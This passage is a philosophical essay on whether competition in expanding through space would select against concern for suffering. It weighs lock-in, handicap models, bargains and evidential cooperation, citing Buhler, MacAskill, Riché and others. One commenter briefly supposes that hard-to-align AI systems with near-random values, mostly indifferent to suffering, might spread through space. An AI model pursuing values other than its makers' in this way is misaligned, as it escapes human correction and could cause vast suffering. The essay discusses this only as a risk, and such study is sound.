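MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how this could happen. A dominant power could build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any work a human can, and give it the goal of enforcing a constitution. It could store copies in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. A government that could secure its power for only 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Even without a dominant power, whoever first claimed a star system could keep it forever if star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack.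 Competition for territory would then largely end once every star had an owner.

Lock-in would end the curse within a civilisation, but it wouldn't ensure a humane result. If the people in charge at the time didn't care about suffering, their indifference would last.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that lock-in is so easy. He points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values, and that software is immortal in principle but rots in practice. He also objects that MacAskill's earlier book conflates two ways values could become fixed. An immortal power could take over and forbid change, or competition could continue until the fittest values have won. The second would make the curse permanent. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from grabby aliens in roughly a billion years.

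In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi considers three things that could stop competition from deciding the outcome. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Strong agreements between independent powers could do the same, and a strong defensive advantage could let each power ignore the pressure. If competition would prevail without any of these, the probability that none arises is a lower bound on the probability that competition prevails. That bound is 12.5% if each has a 50% chance of arising when the others have failed.

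Assadi uses farming as a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Farming spread across most of the world, although hardly anyone would have chosen the result. This is a good precedent for a practice spreading while making lives worse, but not for a practice eliminating concern about that harm.

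### A one per cent handicap

Suppose a cautious group and a careless group start with equal territory and both expand in rounds, but precautions make the cautious group's territory grow by a smaller factor each time. With a 1% handicap, each round multiplies its territory by 99% of the careless group's factor. If the handicap is k, the cautious group's share after n rounds is

(1 − k)ⁿ ÷ [1 + (1 − k)ⁿ].

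| Rounds of expansion | Share with a 0.01% handicap | Share with a 1% handicap | Share with a 10% handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 49.2% | 42.2% |
| 100 | 49.8% | 26.8% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 47.5% | 0.004% | almost nothing |
| 10,000 | 26.9% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The cautious group still holds two-fifths of the territory after three rounds with a 10% handicap, but almost none after 1,000 rounds with a 1% handicap.

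The number of rounds of settlement depends on how far civilisations travel in each one. Colonists who cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in hops of 10 light years need 10,000 rounds. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, which fly straight to distant galaxies, need only two or three. Sandberg notes that evolutionary pressure has many more generations to build up with short hops than with long-range settlement.

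The table also assumes that the handicap recurs every round, but research completed before the first launch would handicap the cautious group only once. The outcome also depends on the starting shares. A cautious group that began with 99% of the territory and had a 1% handicap every round would keep its majority for about 460 rounds. Once the territory is full, neither group can grow unless it can take land from the other.

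In a winner-takes-all race, such as one between groups leaving the same planet, a small advantage can decide the outcome without compounding, but it doesn't guarantee a win. If caution reduced the humane group's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, and the same race took place in a thousand civilisations, humane groups would still end up controlling about 450 of them. Caution would make humane values rare only if it caused humane groups to lose nearly every race.

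### Joining the expansionists

Humane agents might do better to join the positive utilitarians and argue for caution from inside. Buhler expects them to try, but thinks selection would gradually remove them because they would slow the project down. Some would change their values, others would lose their positions, and the few who stayed and still cared about suffering would be those who hadn't argued very hard for caution.

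The outcome depends on how much the expansionists need the humane members. Suppose the humane members supply 20% of a project's ships and ask for precautions that reduce its size by 2%. The project reaches 98% of its full size if the leaders agree and 80% if the humane members leave, so even leaders who care nothing about suffering should agree. Buhler's prediction is more plausible where the leaders can easily replace the humane members, or where a rival is so close behind that a 2% loss would decide the race. It also becomes more plausible over time if each generation of leaders chooses its successors for speed.

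### The comparison with the alignment tax

In Buhler's comparison of the penalty with the alignment tax, humane agents are like developers who spend more on AI safety than their rivals. In a comment under *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, he uses the same comparison to predict that "pure grabbers" would beat "safe grabbers", who want to expand only if they can do it safely.

The comparison is right about the incentives. In both cases, the careful side is better off if precautions come to require few resources or if everyone has to take them.

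But an AI developer that skips safety work may lose control of its own system, which it doesn't want, so evidence of danger gives it a selfish reason to slow down. Positive utilitarians who cause suffering lose nothing by their own standards, so no evidence about suffering would change their minds. They would hold back only if they came to care about suffering, or wanted something that humane agents could offer in exchange.

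In premise 4 of the curse, "no comparable handicap" means only that positive utilitarians are spared the extra caution that concern for suffering adds. They still take some precautions, because they also have reason to guard against wars and near misses.

### Too few competitors, or too little time

A commenter under *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* thinks selection between civilisations is extremely weak and selection within them is fairly weak. Strong selection requires many diverse agents to compete over a long period, with the successful ones gaining influence or reproducing more. On Earth, the people trying to control AGI seem more grabby than average, but not drastically.

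Buhler replies that the race for space hasn't begun, so its effects shouldn't be visible yet. He imagines an AGI that remains under human control and helps competing groups get what they want. The safe grabbers would then either lose to the pure grabbers or join them and gradually disappear. He agrees that this requires values to remain open to change after AGI arrives. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AGI would lock values in.

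The present may also be a poor guide to how strong selection can get. Buhler borrows Hanson's phrase "the Dream Time" for an era in which people are rich enough to believe and value almost anything and still survive. Assadi adds that technology now changes so fast that no set of practices stays advantageous for long. If progress slowed, selection would have time to work again. Assadi suggests that if wealth stopped growing while populations kept rising, people might fall back to subsistence and have little to spare for anything except competing.

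Another commenter asked Buhler whether preventing suffering makes values harder to spread, since religious people put a great deal of effort into worship and still seem to have more children than others. Buhler answered that religions would have spread much less if they had cared more about the suffering of the people they were trying to convert. This answer fits conversion by force better than conversion by charity, where concern for suffering can attract followers. But that advantage may not carry over to settling empty star systems, where there is no one to convert.

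### Speed limits and narrow paths

A strong objection to selection between civilisations is that even mildly expansionist ones might travel at nearly the speed of light. They could still differ in when they launched and where they were willing to settle, but a short delay hardly matters between distant neighbours. The objection is much weaker against competition between groups from one planet, where a small head start could still decide the outcome.

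The number of routes to advanced technology could matter more. If every route involves creating minds that suffer, an agent that refuses to create them would lose the race even with only one competitor and one round. This would rule out agents with a penalty above 1 and those with an absolute rule against creating such minds. An agent with a penalty of 0.2 expects five times as much value as disvalue, so it might go ahead despite regretting the suffering. Many of the agents that went ahead could still want to reduce suffering once they had the technology.

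In a comment on Buhler's post about suffering, one reader suggested that suffering-focused agents might win by triggering false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread outwards, destroying everything it reached, and that no rival could stop. Buhler hadn't considered this and said he knew too little physics to judge it. He thought selection for such values would be more complicated and fragile than selection for agents who keep expanding.

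### Whether success requires better values

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a society can keep creating knowledge only if it values tolerance, truth, rationality and optimism. Without them it protects its dogmas, and its errors accumulate. Another of Buhler's commenters applies this to space. A civilisation would need a lot of new knowledge to expand successfully, so it would have to be good at correcting errors, and it would correct moral errors as well as scientific ones. It would come to oppose suffering, or have a good moral explanation of why reducing it wasn't best.

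Buhler had already answered a similar idea in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*. Even if there is a moral truth to discover, he sees no reason to think that values in line with it would compete better than the grabbiest ones. Factory farming supports his view, because industrial societies have been very good at correcting scientific errors but have also raised animals in conditions that many earlier societies might have found horrifying. One commenter responds that concern for other people has grown from the tribe to the nation and beyond, along with trade and cooperation. That may be true, but it has grown most where people can trade, vote or fight back, and programs that suffer inside a machine could not do any of these.

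Deutsch's argument also applies best while there is still a lot to learn. A civilisation that had perfected its technology might gain little from staying open to criticism, and it could keep expanding for billions of years afterwards.

Selection acts on values before any race for space begins, and the earlier stages don't all favour the same ones. A commenter under *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* lists natural selection, cultural evolution and the risk of self-destruction. Natural selection can favour helping relatives, returning favours and earning a good reputation. A species that cooperates badly may destroy itself with nuclear or biological weapons before it can settle anywhere, much as Sagan and Newman supposed. But decisions about space might be made by a few people who had won a series of contests for money, status and power, and those contests could reward ambition more than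 compassion.

The same commenter adds that artificial intelligence could undo some of this selection. If aligning AI with its makers' values is difficult, some of the agents that spread through space will be AI systems whose values are much closer to a random draw from all possible values. Most such systems would probably be indifferent to suffering, but this would result from a design failure rather than competition for territory.

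The case for the curse is strongest for groups from the same planet whose values can still change and who either expand in many short hops or race for a prize that one of them can take entirely. It is weak for distant civilisations whose values are already fixed. Buhler says he is deeply uncertain how significant the effect is, and nobody has estimated it.

### Neglect later, and fewer threats

If the curse is strong, Buhler infers, people who care about the long-term future should give more priority to s-risks now. In the largest futures, those in control would tend to care about pleasure much more than about suffering. We could rely on them, to some extent, to create good things, but not to prevent astronomical suffering. Few people work on s-risks even today, and later there might be fewer still. (The curse also bears on the value of human survival, since aliens might be no worse than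 our own descendants.)

The inference holds only if today's work lasts. If competition is harsh enough to eliminate concern for suffering, it will probably also eliminate any safeguard that slows expansion. Buhler partly avoids this problem by proposing that we develop effective safeguards against near misses, so that AI systems focused on creating value could prevent suffering without giving up much. Agents indifferent to suffering might keep a safeguard that required almost no sacrifice, especially if it also protected the happiness they wanted. They would have no reason to keep one that required a large sacrifice, so the most useful early work may be to reduce that sacrifice.

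A commenter on Buhler's post points out that the curse might make s-risks less likely as well as more neglected. If fewer agents mind suffering, those who do will control fewer resources, and there may be fewer conflicts that cause suffering, since threats of torture work only on agents who mind it.

Buhler agrees that this could happen if selection made agents roughly indifferent to suffering, though only for risks far enough in the future that selection has had time to act. If agents still cared but less than we do, he isn't sure how conflicts would change. If selection went further and agents came to value suffering, perhaps as a part of life that makes joy meaningful, every kind of s-risk would become more likely. Even if agents were indifferent, he expects no such reduction in near misses or in suffering that is a by-product of useful work. In the invented table of outcomes used earlier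 to estimate the suffering ratio, lasting conflict accounted for only 8 of the 99.5 units of expected suffering, so removing it would leave about 92% of the total.

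## What changes if others would take the resources anyway

The rule that expansion is worthwhile when the disvalue penalty is below 1 compares expanding with leaving the territory unused. It can give the wrong answer if somebody else would settle the galaxies that a humane agent passes up.

Let N be the expected net value, in the agent's own judgement, of what others would do with the resources if the agent stayed home. N is negative if they would do more harm than good. Careless expansion is better than staying home when V(1 − δ) is greater than N, which means

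δ < 1 − N/V.

Suppose the agent's plan would create 1,000 units of value. If rivals would turn the same territory into a net loss of 300, the highest penalty at which the agent should still expand rises from 1 to 1.3. An agent with a penalty of 1.2 would do 200 units of net harm by expanding, which is less than the 300 its rivals would do. If the rivals would instead produce a net gain of 600, the limit falls to 0.4. An agent with a penalty of 0.5 should then leave the territory to them, because its own expansion would produce a net gain of only 500.

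The baseline also affects how much an agent should give up for precautions. If precautions lose it a share c of its territory, and rivals take that share, removing a fraction r of the disvalue is worthwhile when

c < δr ÷ (1 − δ + δr − N/V).

The table applies this to an agent with a penalty of 0.2. The last column assumes a rival 10,000 light years away, so the agent loses a tenth of its half if it pauses for 1,000 years.

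| Net value of rivals' use (N/V) | Highest penalty at which to expand | Territory worth losing to halve the disvalue | Penalty needed after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.3 | 8.3% | below 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 11% | below 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% | below 0.18 |

An agent can afford to be three times as generous with precautions if its neighbours would use the lost territory well.

### When concern for suffering favours speed

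Suppose an agent's settlements would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, while a rival's settlements in the same space would contain the same happiness but 200 units of suffering. The gain from getting there first depends on the moral weight the agent gives to suffering.

| Moral weight (w) | Penalty (δ) | Value of own settlements | Value of rival's settlements | Gain from getting there first |
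|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 950 | 800 | 150 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 500 | −1,000 | 1,500 |
| 30 | 1.5 | −500 | −5,000 | 4,500 |

The agent that penalizes suffering most heavily has the most to gain from taking the resources before others do, though it would never expand into an empty universe. A positive utilitarian who cared about happiness wherever it occurred wouldn't mind who took them. Concern for suffering can therefore be a reason to expand faster, which complicates Buhler's picture of humane agents as more hesitant to expand.

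The agent gains only by causing less suffering than its rival would. If it could win the territory only by dropping the precautions that reduce suffering, it would create 200 units of suffering itself and gain nothing. The rival must also be likely enough to take the territory if the agent doesn't. With a weight of 30, the agent's settlements are a tenth as bad as the rival's, so the agent should expand only if that chance is above 10%.

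### Whether anyone else would come

Maxime Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) estimates how much of the territory humanity could settle would go to other civilisations if humanity never left Earth. Riché uses two existing models of how often spacefaring civilisations arise and how they spread. The best guess is that others would recover about 84% of the resources and the rest would go unclaimed. Riché got this figure by measuring areas in pixels on a graph from Tristan Cook's 2022 simulations. A more conservative model, published by Lukas Finnveden in 2019, implies 64%.

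Both figures are based on evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. A large enough universe contains exact copies of us facing the same decision. Riché weights each possible universe by the resources that the descendants of all these copies would control. Universes with very few civilisations contain few copies, so they get little weight. The average is therefore weighted towards universes with enough civilisations that others would take most of the resources we left.

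Causal decision theory counts only what an agent's choice causes, so it excludes the copies. The share that others would recover is then at most 50% on Cook's model and at most 1% on Finnveden's. The decision theory matters more here than the astronomical model.

Riché also considers two corrections. Stars burn fuel before a later civilisation reaches them, which might reduce the 84% to about 79%. On the other hand, Earth will stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so a different species might build a spacefaring civilisation here after us.

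The 84% is a share of resources and doesn't measure how well others would use them. If others would create as much value per star as the agent, N/V is 0.84 × (1 − their penalty). The agent's limit then falls to 0.33 if their penalty is 0.2 and rises to 1.84 if it is 2. If their penalty is exactly the same as the agent's, the limit stays at 1, because they would produce 84% of both the value and the disvalue that the agent would have produced. The agent's decision then matters only about a sixth as much as it would in an empty universe, but the right choice is the same.

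There is also an argument for ignoring other civilisations. A commenter under Buhler's *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* points out that the first civilisation to reach this stage can't know that it is first. If every civilisation acted as though it were first, the one that really was would act appropriately. This would mean setting N to zero in the formula. Buhler thought it a good point but wasn't sure that everyone should follow it, because of the risk of conflict between civilisations. An agent that assumed it had no neighbours would be badly prepared if it met one.

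### Whether others would do worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that whether colonisation by our descendants would be good or bad, colonisation by others would be worse. Our considered preferences probably depend partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely to share them than aliens are.

They derive what this means for someone deciding whether human survival is desirable, and the same algebra applies to expansion. Let p be the probability that others would colonise the territory, and a the total value and disvalue they would create as a fraction of ours. Let b be their ratio of value to disvalue as a fraction of our ratio, so that their penalty is δ/b. Written in terms of δ, their result is

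N/V = p × a × (1 + δ) × (b − δ) ÷ (b + δ).

Suppose others would come with probability 0.5, create as much in total as we would, and have twice our penalty. The table shows the results for V = 1.

| Our penalty | Net value of expanding | Net value of leaving it to others | Gain from expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | −0.50 | −0.63 | 0.13 |
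| 3 | −2.00 | −1.43 | −0.57 |

Comparing expansion with a baseline in which others take the resources makes it look less valuable to the optimist with a penalty of 0.2 and more valuable to the optimist with a penalty of 0.7. The moderate pessimist, with a penalty of 1.5, now supports expansion. In this example, support ends at a penalty of about 1.8.

That shift depends heavily on a. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that aliens might care about things we are indifferent to, so their colonies could contain little that we find good or bad. If others would create only a tenth as much in total, the limit would be about 1.04, almost the same as in an empty universe.

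Buhler accepts that human descendants may be preferable in futures where civilisations don't spread far. But he thinks competition would push the largest civilisations, human or alien, towards the same lack of concern for suffering. If so, b would be close to 1. His reply requires impartiality, meaning that we don't prefer a future merely because humans made it, and it requires aliens to be about as likely as humans to value things like pleasure. He is sure of the first requirement but not the second, so he grants that Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument still has some force.

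A commenter on Buhler's post objects that the reply depends on two assumptions: that selection is one of the main forces shaping a civilisation's values, and that civilisations that began with very different values would end up with similar ones. The commenter doubts both, partly because biological and cultural evolution have produced very diverse results even under strong and fairly uniform pressures.

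Another commenter responds that very different species can still be alike in one respect. Crabs are nothing like lions, but nearly every species is selfish or cares only about close relatives. The commenter adds that civilisations needn't converge, because equal expected value is enough. Suppose a human future would be worth 2, and we would otherwise be replaced by one of two equally likely alien civilisations, whose futures would be worth 1 and 3. The average alien future is worth 2, so we have no reason to prefer our own, even though whichever civilisation replaced us would produce a future of different value. The first commenter agreed that this weaker claim is enough.

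The rejoinder's logic is correct, but someone still has to show that the averages are equal. Riché starts from the principle that humanity is probably typical, but we have no other civilisation to compare it with.

Our descendants may also share fewer of our values than Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people's values seem close today partly because nobody has reflected for very long. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. With advanced technology, people could also redesign their own minds, so some of our descendants might be as foreign to us as aliens.

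Even if an agent's colonies would be worth the same on average as anyone else's, the agent can take precautions only in its own. Suppose careless expansion would be worth 800 units whoever did it, and the agent could raise the value of its own expansion to 900 by taking precautions. It would then have a reason to expand carefully but no reason to expand carelessly.

### Suffering caused and suffering allowed

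Buhler suspects that humane agents mind the suffering they are "responsible for" more than the suffering they fail to prevent. Such an agent ignores part of the suffering that would occur if it didn't expand. Suppose its expansion would create 1,000 units of value and 1,500 of suffering, while a rival would create 1,000 and 2,500 in the same territory. If the agent counts all suffering equally, it compares −500 with −1,500 and expands. If it counts the rival's suffering at 40%, it compares −500 with 0 and doesn't expand, and the universe ends up with 1,000 more units of suffering. It expands only if it counts the rival's suffering at more than 60%.

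This can still formally be expected-value reasoning. The agent can include who caused the suffering in its description of each outcome, assign values accordingly and choose the option with the highest expected value. But two agents with the same concerns would then rank the same outcome differently, and both could end up worse off by their own standards.

Suppose two civilisations can each cause 10 units of suffering to prevent an accident in which the other would cause 30. Each counts suffering caused by the other at 20%. Stepping in counts as 10 units and refusing as 6, so both refuse. Each then causes 30 units and allows the other to cause 30, which it counts as 36 in total. If both had stepped in, each would have counted 12. An agent that cared only about the amount of suffering, not who caused it, would have stepped in.

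Magnus Vinding's book *Suffering Focused Ethics* (2020) describes "omission bias", the tendency to judge harmful omissions much more leniently than harmful acts. Vinding suggests that the two seem so different largely because we expect others to punish us more for acts. Suffering is just as bad for the victim either way, so someone who wants the best outcome shouldn't treat harmful acts and omissions very differently.

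That seems right for an agent that cares only about outcomes, but such an agent still has reason to be wary of its estimate of N. Any group that wants territory can tell itself that its rivals would be crueller, and these groups can't all be right. The agent should estimate N more sceptically, for example by assuming that strangers are about as decent as itself unless it has evidence otherwise. Giving less weight to the rival's victims would be a poor way to correct for a self-serving forecast.

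### When both sides can afford to be careful

Two humane civilisations that distrust each other might race even though both would prefer to go slowly. Suppose each can settle half of a region. A half settled carelessly contains 1,000 units of value and 200 of suffering, for a net value of 800. Precautions reduce the suffering to 50, which raises the net value to 950. If only one civilisation is careful, the careless one leaves earlier and takes part of the other's half. Suppose also that each civilisation cares only about what happens in its own territory, so it sets N at zero.

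| Choices of A and B | Net values for A and B if a lone careful side loses 10% of its half | Net values if it loses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 950, 950 | 950, 950 |
| A careful, B careless | 855, 880 | 665, 1,040 |
| A careless, B careful | 880, 855 | 1,040, 665 |
| Both careless | 800, 800 | 800, 800 |

Whatever the other side does, each side does better by being careful when the loss is 10% and by being careless when it is 30%. The 30% case is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides get 800 when they could have had 950 if both had been careful.

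Mutual caution is stable if neither side would gain by abandoning it alone. If t is the share of its half that a lone careful side loses, the condition is

t < δr ÷ (1 − δ).

Here δ is 0.2 and precautions remove three quarters of the suffering, so the limit is about 19%. It would be 75% at a penalty of 0.5 and zero at a penalty of 0. A heavy penalty is a disadvantage against rivals who don't mind suffering, but it makes restraint easier to sustain among actors who do.

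Distance also helps make mutual caution stable, because a pause loses less territory to a distant rival. If expansion is close to light speed, mutual caution is stable for a pause of up to about 1,900 years between civilisations 10,000 light years apart, but for hardly any pause between groups on the same planet.

The limit also depends on how each side values the other's settlements. If each valued the other's careful settlements at 500 units per half instead of zero, the limit would rise from 19% to 50%. If each expected the other to do net harm of 300 units, it would fall to 14%. Two civilisations that valued each other's settlements as highly as their own would never have a reason to race.

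Where t is too large, the civilisations could agree on a boundary in advance and keep to it whoever arrives first. Neither would then lose territory by being careful. Groups on the same planet need such an agreement most, and they can enforce it best because they can inspect each other's launch sites. Distant civilisations couldn't carry out such inspections, but they would gain less by cheating.

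### Trading with agents that care less

A boundary doesn't change what happens beyond it. Tomasik thinks people who want to reduce suffering should let others pursue their "spacefaring dreams" in exchange for stronger safety measures.

Such a bargain can benefit both sides because they want different things. Suppose one group gives suffering and happiness equal weight, and its half of the region would contain 1,000 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. Precautions would cut the happiness by 5% and the suffering by 90%. The group wouldn't take them on its own, because it would lose 50 units of happiness to prevent 18 of suffering. Its neighbours care so much about suffering that they intend to leave their half empty.

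The neighbours could offer a quarter of their half in exchange for precautions everywhere. The first group would then create about 1,188 units of happiness and 2.5 of suffering, for a net value of 1,185 instead of 980. Total suffering would fall from 20 to 2.5, even though the settled territory would grow by 25%, so even neighbours who gave happiness no weight would prefer this. An offer of about 3.4% of the neighbours' half would be enough for the first group to accept.

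The neighbours still need some assurance that the precautions will last after they hand over the territory. They could hand it over in stages, or insist on precautions built into the settlers' machines from the start. If neither is possible, they should keep the territory.

MacAskill and Moorhouse at Forethought also put more hope in bargains than in agreement about values. They think a nearly ideal future is a narrow target, and that we are most likely to reach it if some people find roughly the right moral view and then trade or compromise with everyone else. They think this would work only under the right conditions.

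### Cooperation without contact

Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents can cooperate even if they are too far apart to communicate. If a distant agent reasons much as I do, my taking its values into account makes it more likely that it takes mine into account. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

The prisoner's dilemma above shows how this could work. With a 30% loss, carelessness is the better choice for a civilisation that treats its rival's decision as independent of its own. But if the two are certain to choose alike, the only possible results are 950 each and 800 each, so caution is better. The match doesn't have to be perfect. If m is the probability that the other side makes the same choice, caution has the higher expected value when

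950m + 665(1 − m) > 800m + 1,040(1 − m),

or when m is above about 71%.

ECL extends this reasoning to vast numbers of agents with many different values. Oesterheld concludes that to get the full benefit, they should all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. An agent that doesn't mind suffering would then have a reason to prevent it for the sake of distant agents that do.

Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* applies this to people who want to create very good futures and people who mainly want to prevent suffering. It tentatively suggests that each side should care at least 10% as much about the other's values as about its own. That could be enough to replace the bargain over territory. In that bargain, the precautions would leave the first group 32 units worse off by its own standards, but someone who gave suffering 100 times as much weight would count them as a gain of 1,750.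 A tenth of that gain is 175, which is more than 32, so the first group should take the precautions even if it gets nothing in return. This assumes that the two sides' units are comparable, which is as doubtful here as it was in averaging over moral weights.

Another reason for doubt, noted in *Implications of ECL*, is that a person's choice may be stronger evidence about people who share their values than about people who don't, which would reduce the weight that the other side's values deserve. The argument also doesn't apply to anyone who cares only about what happens in the part of the universe they can affect directly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, says in its *Overview* of work on the subject that ECL is not currently a research priority for it.

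ECL could also make N larger, because it gives an agent a reason to value what aliens want even without sharing their tastes. Finnveden would be surprised if the argument justified giving a random alien civilisation's values more than half the weight of our own. Finnveden also estimates that no one else could reach about a third of the space we could settle. On those figures, staying home would still lose at least two thirds of the value of a good human future.

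An agent that rejects evidential decision theory can't appeal to ECL or use Riché's 84%. An agent that accepts the theory can use the 84% without accepting ECL, because the 84% requires only that our choices match those of our exact copies. To cooperate through ECL with agents that weigh suffering differently, our choices must be evidence about theirs.
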